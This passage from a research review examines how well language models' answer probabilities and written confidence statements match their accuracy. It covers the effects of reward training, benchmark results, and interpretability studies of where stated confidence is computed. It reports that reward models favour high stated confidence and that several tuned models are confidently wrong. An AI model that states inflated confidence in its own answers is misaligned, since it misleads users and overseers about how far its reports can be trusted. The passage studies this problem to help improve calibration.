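The same model's written numbers were less well calibrated on the income task, with an ECE of 0.27. A low ECE also did not always mean that the numbers were informative. Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.01 on the employment task with either method, but its written numbers had an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

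In these tasks the model states the chance of a fact about a stranger, not its confidence in its own answer. People often write about employment rates by age or education, and they usually take the numbers from data, so log loss on such text would reward a model for learning probabilities that match reality. This is an inference, but it would explain why a base model could be good at stating the chance that a 40-year-old nurse has a job but bad at stating the chance that its own trivia answer is right.

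Option probabilities did unusually badly here, staying close to 0.5 in base models even when the description was informative. Some of this may come from averaging over both orders, since a model that always preferred the letter A would get exactly 0.5. The theory also applies only to text that resembles the training text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested models on sorting messages by what the writer wants, gives another example. With a rough measure of confidence in free-text replies, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.40, compared with 0.07 for its option probabilities on MMLU.

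The usual ranking reverses more sharply on competition mathematics problems. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, apparently in their base versions. The ECE was between 0.15 and 0.36 for written confidence and between 0.68 and 0.75 for the probability of the answer's tokens.

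But the two numbers measure different things. The models rated each problem before solving it, and the researchers compared the average of 50 such ratings with the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. The answer's tokens come after a page of working that has nearly settled what the answer will be, so they can have a probability close to 1 even if an early step was wrong. Averaging many ratings also preserves information that a single rating loses. Even so, the written ratings were far from calibrated. Miao and Ungar could predict accuracy much better from the network's internal activity, so poor ratings don't mean that the model lacked the information.

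None of the 2026 studies discussed here found a base model whose written confidence in its own answers was well calibrated on every question set. The favourable results were limited to specific combinations of model and task.

### What examples in the prompt might do

GPT-3's written confidence became much better calibrated when the prompt contained 50 examples. The examples may lead the model to imitate an author whose stated confidence is well calibrated. Another possibility is that the model already has some internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, and learns from the examples which numbers correspond to which strengths of that signal.

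The P(True) results favour a mapping, at least for that measure, because the examples changed the scale but barely changed the ranking. But examples also give the model simpler information, such as the expected format and how often answers are right overall. A model could reduce its ECE just by moving all its ratings towards that overall rate.

A few examples may not be enough to teach a model to state calibrated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which three tuned models stated their confidence with and without three examples. The examples improved all three models' Brier scores on school mathematics by less than 0.003 and worsened them on trivia by up to 0.027. Three examples can show a model the format, but they give it little information about how to use a scale with a hundred steps.

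An experiment could separate the two explanations by using subjects in which people and the model have different strengths. The examples in the prompt would come from subjects where both succeed about equally often, such as history and geography, so the stated confidence would fit a calibrated person and the model equally well. The test questions would come from one subject that is easy for people and hard for the model, and another where the reverse is true. For GPT-3, arithmetic and computer security would have worked. If the examples lead the model to imitate a human author, its stated confidence should follow the person's ability and be high on arithmetic and low on security. If they teach the model to map its own signal to stated confidence, that confidence should be low on arithmetic and high on security.

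A second version could replace the numbers with invented words, say "blick" beside answers to questions the model usually gets right and "dax" beside answers to those it usually gets wrong. No author in the training text uses these words for confidence, so the model would have no habit to imitate. It could still learn to write "dax" after questions that merely look difficult. The test should therefore include a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both sampled from the model. If "blick" followed the right answers more often than the wrong ones, the model would have to be using information about the answer and not just the question. With subjects chosen as before, the experiment could also show whether that information reflects what the model knows or what people usually know.

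## How tuning changes both kinds of confidence

In base models, answer probabilities are usually better calibrated than written confidence. Tuning can reverse this. It tends to make answer probabilities less calibrated, while its effect on written confidence depends on what the training rewards.

### Two findings from 2023

GPT-4 is the best-known example of tuning harming calibration. Plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* show that the model's probabilities for answer letters were much worse calibrated after tuning than before.

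Tian and colleagues tested whether tuned models could make up for this by writing their confidence. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 70B, with questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. They compared the agreement among ten sampled replies, their stand-in for answer probability, with probabilities that the model wrote beside one guess, or beside each of four guesses. GPT-4's calibration errors were:

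| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten replies | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Written, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Written, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The paper's main result is that written confidence often halved the calibration error, but this happened mostly when the model gave several guesses. With one guess, written confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but halved it in only three, all on TriviaQA. With four guesses, it halved the error in eight. Tian and colleagues compare the effect of giving several guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

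Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which appeared within weeks of that study. On eight sets of questions, mostly about reasoning and professional knowledge, GPT-4's written confidence had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.63. GPT-3.5's had an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.55, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

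A model that mostly states confidence between 80% and 100%, as these did, looks well calibrated on tasks where it is right about 90% of the time. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school mathematics, it stated 100% confidence in every answer. It got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence didn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Xiong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, and the resulting confidence had an ECE of 0.18 over five question sets, about the same as the 0.19 from agreement among five replies. Agreement was better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.65. So asking for several guesses can bring stated confidence closer to the model's accuracy without making it the best guide to which answers are wrong.

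### What reward does to answer probabilities

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Reward has a different optimum. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and on questions like it the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. A model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the more likely answer with probability q, its expected reward is

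0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

At q = 0.6, which would be calibrated, the expected reward is 0.52, and at q = 1 it is 0.60. The model earns the most reward by always giving the same answer, but its probability then no longer measures how likely that answer is to be right.

Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. With a standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a strength β, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to

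old probability × exp(expected reward ÷ β).

If β is 0.1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 92%, and one that starts at 80% rises to 99.9%. The answers stay in the same order, so someone with enough graded answers could still translate 92% back to 60%. A small sample loses much of this information, because ten replies all agree almost every time at 99.9% and still do so about 42% of the time at 92%. This may be one reason agreement between replies did poorly in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

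The evidence on answer probabilities mostly fits this account. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports the worst calibration for models tuned with DPO, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same in their Mistral comparison. But tuning doesn't always harm calibration, since Müller and colleagues found that agreement was well calibrated in several families of tuned models.

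Tuning doesn't have to distort a written probability in the same way. If "60%" is the best thing to write, a model can put all its probability on the token "60" and the statement is still accurate. Whether "60%" is the best thing to write depends on how the training scores written probabilities.

### Reward models that prefer high numbers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on pairs of replies to predict which one people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. The researchers took pairs of replies from a standard test, one better and one worse, and added a random confidence score to each, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10.

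When two copies of a reply differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence. They did so even for the worse reply of a pair, although they usually gave the better reply a higher reward when no confidence scores were attached. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to state high confidence whether or not it was right.

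Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after this kind of training. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wider range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. The researchers say ordinary reward training worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons.

Better accuracy explains at least some of that improvement. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and ECE gives its average stated confidence, which was about 99% before training and nearly 100% after it. On that assumption, ECE fell because accuracy rose, while stated confidence barely changed.

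The ordinary training runs also contained no requests for confidence, so the reward model's bias toward high numbers could affect them only indirectly. A further run tested the bias's effect more directly by adding such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's ECE was higher than after the ordinary run in nine of 12 comparisons. On science questions answered without written reasoning, its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that a biased reward model can ruin written confidence. The team also trained for calibration by correcting the reward, and got lower calibration errors.

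### One speaker instead of many

A base model's confidence statements are a weighted average over the many kinds of author who might have written the page. Tuning moves most of the weight to one speaker, the assistant, and trains how that speaker talks. A prompt in chat format then signals the assistant's turn, whatever the subject. This could explain why tuned models are more confident in an answer in the assistant's turn than in the same answer in the user's turn.

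Calibration is easier to train with one speaker because developers can fit the assistant's confidence to the model's own abilities instead of relying on people who find different questions hard. But a bad habit can also spread to every subject. If raters reward a firm tone in answers about cooking, the assistant may become firmer about medicine too.

Such habits seem to vary between tuned models. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale from 0 to 100, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated confidence only near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Both companies presumably train on a lot of similar web text, so tuning is a likely source of the difference, but the models also differ in size and ability.

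### The case for asking the model

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that people who want probabilities about the world should ask a model for them explicitly instead of reading its token probabilities. In their view, a token probability can reflect how people write, which response is best, or how likely an event is, and these often differ.

They illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and a model continues three texts about it:

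- **A sentence about a toss.** The probability of "heads" depends on how often writers use the word in such sentences. Models tend to favour "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin.
- **A prediction of an unseen toss.** Someone who wants to be right should always predict heads, which succeeds 60% of the time. Predicting heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest would succeed only 52% of the time. The ideal probability of "heads" is therefore 100%.
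- **A report of the coin's bias.** The right text is "60%", and a model can write it with complete certainty.

To generalize the example, Wagner and Abend treat text as the work of someone with beliefs and goals. The probability of a text is an average over the writer's possible goals, much like the earlier average over kinds of author. A prediction has the same probability as the event only if the writer's beliefs are correct and the writer chooses predictions at random in proportion to those beliefs, which people who want to be right have no reason to do.

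Text matches real frequencies more closely when writers report events they have seen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a witness always reports the result, "heads" appears in 60% of the reports. But people leave out what seems obvious. Models associate bananas with green more than they should, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to factual answers. One model might answer a question about someone's birthday with "March 22, 1958", and another might give the same date but add that it isn't sure. If neither has a better guess, both should give that date every time. Both models then assign the date a probability of 100%, although only one is confident. On this view, researchers make a category mistake when they call a tuned model miscalibrated because its answer probabilities exceed its accuracy. Those probabilities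 were never meant to measure accuracy.

When a model explicitly reports a probability, giving the best response doesn't conflict with giving the right probability, because they are the same thing. The report also refers to the event directly, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of different wordings. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. These advantages are a good argument for training models to report probabilities, and they explain why tuning can ruin the probabilities a model assigns to its answers without necessarily ruining the ones it writes.

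An untrained confidence report may still be inaccurate. Wagner and Abend accept that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they attribute this to the model's knowledge or reasoning rather than to the objective. The objective is at fault in at least two cases. A base model that continues "The probability of heads is" predicts what people write, and they may write "50%" because they expect coins to be fair. A tuned model can have the information needed to give the right number and still write a higher one if its reward model gives high numbers better scores.

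Wagner and Abend's case against token probabilities also works best for an ideal model. A perfect model of exam pages with correct answer keys would give the right letter a probability near 100%, so its probabilities would contain no useful uncertainty. Real models can't predict every answer correctly, so training with log loss leaves useful uncertainty in their probabilities. Wagner and Abend accept that token probabilities can match the probabilities of events when texts report those events faithfully, but they think such texts are uncommon. Exam pages with correct answer keys are an example of such texts.

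### A different winner for the same answers

Many comparisons of answer probability and written confidence change the prompt, which can also change the answers. Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers fixed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four sets, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability in response to the one-guess prompt by Tian and colleagues.

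The researchers then measured a token score for the same guess in different contexts. This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the guess's tokens, which corrects for length. If "Shy" has a probability of 0.50 and "lock" has 0.98, the score is √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. One context contained only the question and the word "Answer:". Another was the full prompt that had produced the guess. The averages were:

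| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Written confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the token score measured after the bare question, but worse than the token score measured after the original prompt. In all 20 combinations, the token score had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question. In eight of them, changing the context clearly reversed whether written confidence or the token score had the higher AUROC.

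The two average ECEs for the token score are almost equal because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Changing the context moved the ECE gap between written confidence and the token score by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap's average size after the bare question (0.304). The measure with the lower ECE clearly switched in eight combinations here too.

These reversals depend partly on accuracy. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high. The scores after the original prompt were closer to the truth in eight of the ten combinations where the model got most questions right, and in none where it got most wrong.

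Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" placed at the start of the assistant's turn, adding this instruction to the bare question raised the token score's average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. The instruction probably matters because a chat model would normally answer in a sentence, so without it, the probability of a bare name partly measures how likely the model is to give a short answer. When the models instead chose a lettered option, and both prompts asked for just a letter, AUROC changed by an average of only 0.043 and the ranking never reversed.

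Kim and Kang found similar effects in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. In base models the effects were smaller and had no consistent direction, but three of the five base models followed the required format on fewer than 40% of questions. They did not test closed models or answers given after written reasoning.

Written confidence also depended on how the answer was spelled. When the researchers supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability, a correct TriviaQA answer got 11 points more in its standard form than in another accepted spelling. Across all four sets, the reference answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question.

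Kim and Kang recommend that researchers who compare the two kinds of confidence report:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answers, and confirmation that the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full prompt used for the token score, including where the answer starts, and how they combined the token probabilities;
- the answer format and the rule for marking answers correct;
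- a measure of ranking such as AUROC as well as ECE, with the method and bins used for ECE;
- uncertainty intervals for the difference, naming a winner only if the interval excludes zero in both contexts;
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model.

They don't consider any context neutral. If a system uses confidence to decide whether to show its own answer, they suggest measuring the token score in the prompt that produced that answer.

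### Stated confidence in models from 2026

Most current commercial models can be compared only on written confidence. One widely quoted figure is the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, computes this error from each model's written confidence. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

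The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026, including these:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 points |

Accuracy plus calibration error gives an upper limit on a model's average stated confidence. The limit is 96% for Gemini but about 80% for Claude and GPT-5 Pro. All five models were badly overconfident, but a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean more caution, because the same high confidence produces a smaller error in a more accurate model. Faulty answer keys may also add to the errors by marking some correct answers wrong. A 2025 investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology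 questions could be wrong.

Newer models can still be confidently wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question-answering agents from six labs, found that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. In one part of the audit, the six labs' models gave 167 wrong answers. Confidence was about 80 or higher for 72% of these and below 50 for only 9%. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure calibration, but they show that users would have had little warning of the errors.

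The most extreme result comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, whereas an estimate of 10.3% for every conjecture would have given a Brier score of about 0.09.

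The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it generally is. Even if its estimates were right on average over all open problems, picking those with high estimates would favour the ones it had overestimated. The estimates also concerned work it had yet to do, rather than answers it had already given. Still, they would have badly misled anyone who used them to decide which conjectures were worth the computing time.

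Prompts can change such results. Hsiao had GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. With revised prompts, every model, older or newer, had a lower calibration error and used a wider range of confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report much better calibration on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, calculations, the exact words of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a person who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

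The best models' confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. But the mix of questions makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model can do well by reporting high confidence on calculations and low confidence on questions about kiosks, without identifying which of its calculations are wrong. Claude was underconfident in all four categories, so tuning doesn't always produce an overconfident model.

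The rate of guessing measures how often a model answers instead of declining when it doesn't know. A model that guesses the kiosk's colour and writes "25%" counts as guessing, even though it may be perfectly calibrated. In the same tests, the Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never declined to answer and instead expressed doubt by giving low numbers. So a high rate of guessing doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is wrong, and a model that often declines may still be overconfident about the answers it gives.

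## What verbalized confidence reads from inside the model

Models that favour 95% and 100% still tend to give higher numbers to right answers than to wrong ones. They could be evaluating their own answers, or predicting how sure people usually are about such questions. It's hard to tell which from the written numbers alone, so several groups have examined the computation that produces them.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

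A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called an activation, which the next layer updates. A mechanism called attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so an activation depends only on the text up to and including its token.

A linear probe predicts an outcome, such as whether an answer was right, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers fit the weights on cases where they know the outcome. If the probe then works on new cases, the activation contains information about the outcome, though the network may not use it.

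To find out what the network uses, researchers change activations while the model runs. In activation steering, they subtract the average activation when stated confidence is low from the average when it is high, then add the resulting direction to a new activation. If the model then states higher confidence, the direction affects what it writes. In activation patching, they corrupt the input, restore a single activation from a run on the original input, and measure how much of the original output this recovers.

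### A signal that forms after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. The model first answered TriviaQA questions. The researchers then showed it each question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. It had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

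The model might evaluate its answer only when it processes the request for a confidence rating. Or it might evaluate the answer automatically after giving it, store the result, and retrieve it when it writes the rating. The line break between the answer and the request can distinguish these possibilities, because at that position the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request.

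For steering, the researchers built a direction from 25 answers with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the colon before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last token before the answer. This pattern fits a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon later.

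The patching experiment replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and the ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the layer 25 activation at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none.

The line-break activation seems to carry a level of confidence that can move from one question to another, rather than the content of the answer. The researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions. When an answer with a high rating received the line-break activation from an unrelated answer with a low rating, its rating fell. The reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not cause these shifts.

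Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked path | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token | none |
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| From the line break to the colon | about 21% | 30–36 |

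The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the hundred or so tokens in between can also carry the signal. When the researchers stopped every later token from drawing on the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break draw on it, 40% changed. The line break is thus an important route but not the only one. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in their tests rather than the sole one.

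Similar effects appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and MMLU questions, and in a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, restoring the line-break activation recovered confidence, but overwriting that activation did no particular harm. The reasoning text apparently held the same information, which the model could still use.

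### What the signal adds to token probabilities

The stored signal could just be the answer probability in another form. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues summarized the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence across answers. The line-break activation explained a further 38%.

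Stated confidence is still a worse guide to correctness than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The additional 38% may include an evaluation of what the answer means, which the probability of a particular string measures poorly, but it may also include factors unrelated to whether the answer is right.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the same Gemma model stated its confidence in each TriviaQA answer and later judged whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities could not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence could (0.74), and a probe at the line break predicted them better still (0.96). The stated confidence therefore contains only part of the information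 in the stored signal.

These figures compare the model's confidence with another of its own judgements, not with whether its answers are correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested both relationships in eight tuned models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later decided whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

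In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. So what stated confidence adds to answer probability may mostly be the model's willingness to give its answer. Stated confidence as a whole still weakly separated right answers from wrong ones.

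Some evidence suggests that the stored signal also contains information about correctness that the rating leaves out. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the line-break activation predicted, with an AUROC of 0.61, whether the new answer would be right. Stated confidence and token probabilities together could not predict this at all.

### Two directions in base models

Base models may work differently. Miao and Ungar found that written confidence was poorly calibrated on competition mathematics, then trained linear probes on the same models. With one prompt, which asked only for a solution, they used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80.

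A second prompt asked for a confidence rating without a solution, and a second probe predicted the number the model would write. At their best, the probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. But their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor verbalized confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". To support this, they use the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each problem, then steer the stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced the calibration error from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral.

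The procedure shows that the activations contain enough information for much better confidence statements. But the probe learned how to extract that information by training on thousands of graded attempts. "Readout failure" suggests that an existing connection is broken, but the base model's training may never have favored forming one.

The accuracy direction may also carry little information specific to this model. A probe that works before the model has answered could be detecting hard problems, which most models get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. Across whole test sets, this usually worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, because the models mostly got the same questions right.

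Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small advantage of around 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. The direction that tracked Qwen's accuracy well may therefore represent how hard a problem is for models in general.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little evidence that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. When trained to judge answers to MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting the correctness of both models' answers. When the researchers hid the answers, the two models predicted either model's success about equally well.

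### Why perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals

The low cosine similarity between the probes' directions does not mean that their outputs are uncorrelated. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, a person's height and weight, both in standard units, with a correlation of 0.7. A probe for height would have the direction (1, 0), and a probe for weight would have the direction (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, but the probes' outputs would still have a correlation of 0.7.

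In general, if w and v are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the probes' outputs is

wᵀΣv,

whereas cosine similarity depends on wᵀv. Cosine similarity ignores how the numbers in the activation vary together. The two measures agree only in special cases, such as when all the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is what one would expect unless two probes happened to rely on the same features in the same way.

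In Kumaran's study of withheld answers, Gemma 4 31B's directions for correctness and for the later decision to withhold an answer had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Yet when answering without written reasoning, every model, including Gemma 4, withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set it was given.

Miao and Ungar recognize that comparing single directions could miss a connection, and they report four further analyses. Two of these don't solve the problem. In one, they measured the angles between larger groups of directions. In the other, they removed one group and checked whether the other signal was still predictable. In the height and weight example, removing height would leave weight perfectly predictable even though the two are correlated.

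In one of the other two analyses, the highest correlation between any combinations of the two groups of directions was 0.40, and the highest in most layers was between 0.23 and 0.36. In the other, the accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. These results, rather than the low cosine similarity, suggest that the two signals are only weakly related in this model.

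The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions seemed to become negative when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined the confidence direction as the high-confidence average minus the low-confidence average, and defined the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to give a solution.

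They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence. But their joint prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to solve the problem. Solving it therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve it might have. The result also doesn't establish that the model gave higher ratings to problems it would fail, because a negative cosine similarity doesn't imply a negative correlation.

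### Components that raise the number

Even if a model has a useful signal, other parts of the network can raise the confidence it states. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) looked for such parts in tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in the model's turn and measured how this changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

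They focused on cases where the substitution sharply lowered confidence, meaning that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. They then traced which components contributed to the difference. The most important ones were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network removed 74% to 79% of its preference for high numbers in these cases.

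Steering ten components away from high confidence reduced the calibration error on all questions, including those not used to find the components. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, moderate steering lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063. Stronger steering lowered it to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering brought confidence closer to accuracy on average, but apparently removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

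A further test on Qwen shows that these components raise confidence in the answer the model originally gave. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with the truth, a plausible mistake or something unrelated. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", they replaced "architect" with "politician", "priest" or "board game". Averaged over many questions, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 points respectively on the researchers' internal scale, so it hardly mattered whether the replacement was true.

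Zhao and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on the model's answer rather than the truth. This is a fair description of the cases they selected, but they excluded wrong answers where substituting the truth raised confidence. When they traced those cases separately, the ten most important components were all different from those in the selected cases. The model seems to have another route by which a correct answer can raise its stated confidence, which makes the results easier to reconcile with an AUROC above 0.5.

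### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kumaran and colleagues describe an automatic evaluation of the answer, Miao and Ungar find stated confidence nearly separate from accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues find components that ignore the truth. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Study | Models | When the model gives its rating | Answers or problems studied |
|---|---|---|---|
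| Kumaran and colleagues | Tuned, mainly 27B | After answering | Right and wrong answers |
| Miao and Ungar | Base, 7–8B | Before solving | Mainly competition mathematics |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tuned, mainly 3B | After answering | Wrong answers that the model favoured over the truth |

Timing is probably the most important difference. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating before the answer estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while a rating afterwards estimates the chance that a particular answer is right. The signal at the line break can't exist until there is an answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the end of the question predicted with an AUROC of 0.68 whether the model would later withhold its answer. Just after the answer, the AUROC was 0.94.

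*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence ratings were generally better calibrated and better at predicting correctness when models gave them after answering rather than before. Most of the improvements were modest, but the largest were in mathematics. Miao and Ungar measured stated confidence before the model answered mathematics questions, when it was likely to have the least information for judging whether it would be correct.

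The effect of tuning is less clear. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between token-based and stated confidence in base models, and about 0 in tuned models. But these correlations use averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, so they don't show how the two measures relate across individual answers. In tuned models, both measures were also often close to their maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

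Kumaran and colleagues did not test base models, so the stored signal they found could come from pretraining, tuning, or both. Miao and Ungar provide evidence that at least the last step, writing the number, survives tuning. They steered the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with a direction taken from the base version, which moved its average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering.

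That direction comes from comparing high and low ratings of the same question, produced by adding notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assume that the model is probably wrong. This is a good way to find what makes the model write a higher number, but it removes the differences between questions, which a model would need to detect to know where it is likely to fail.

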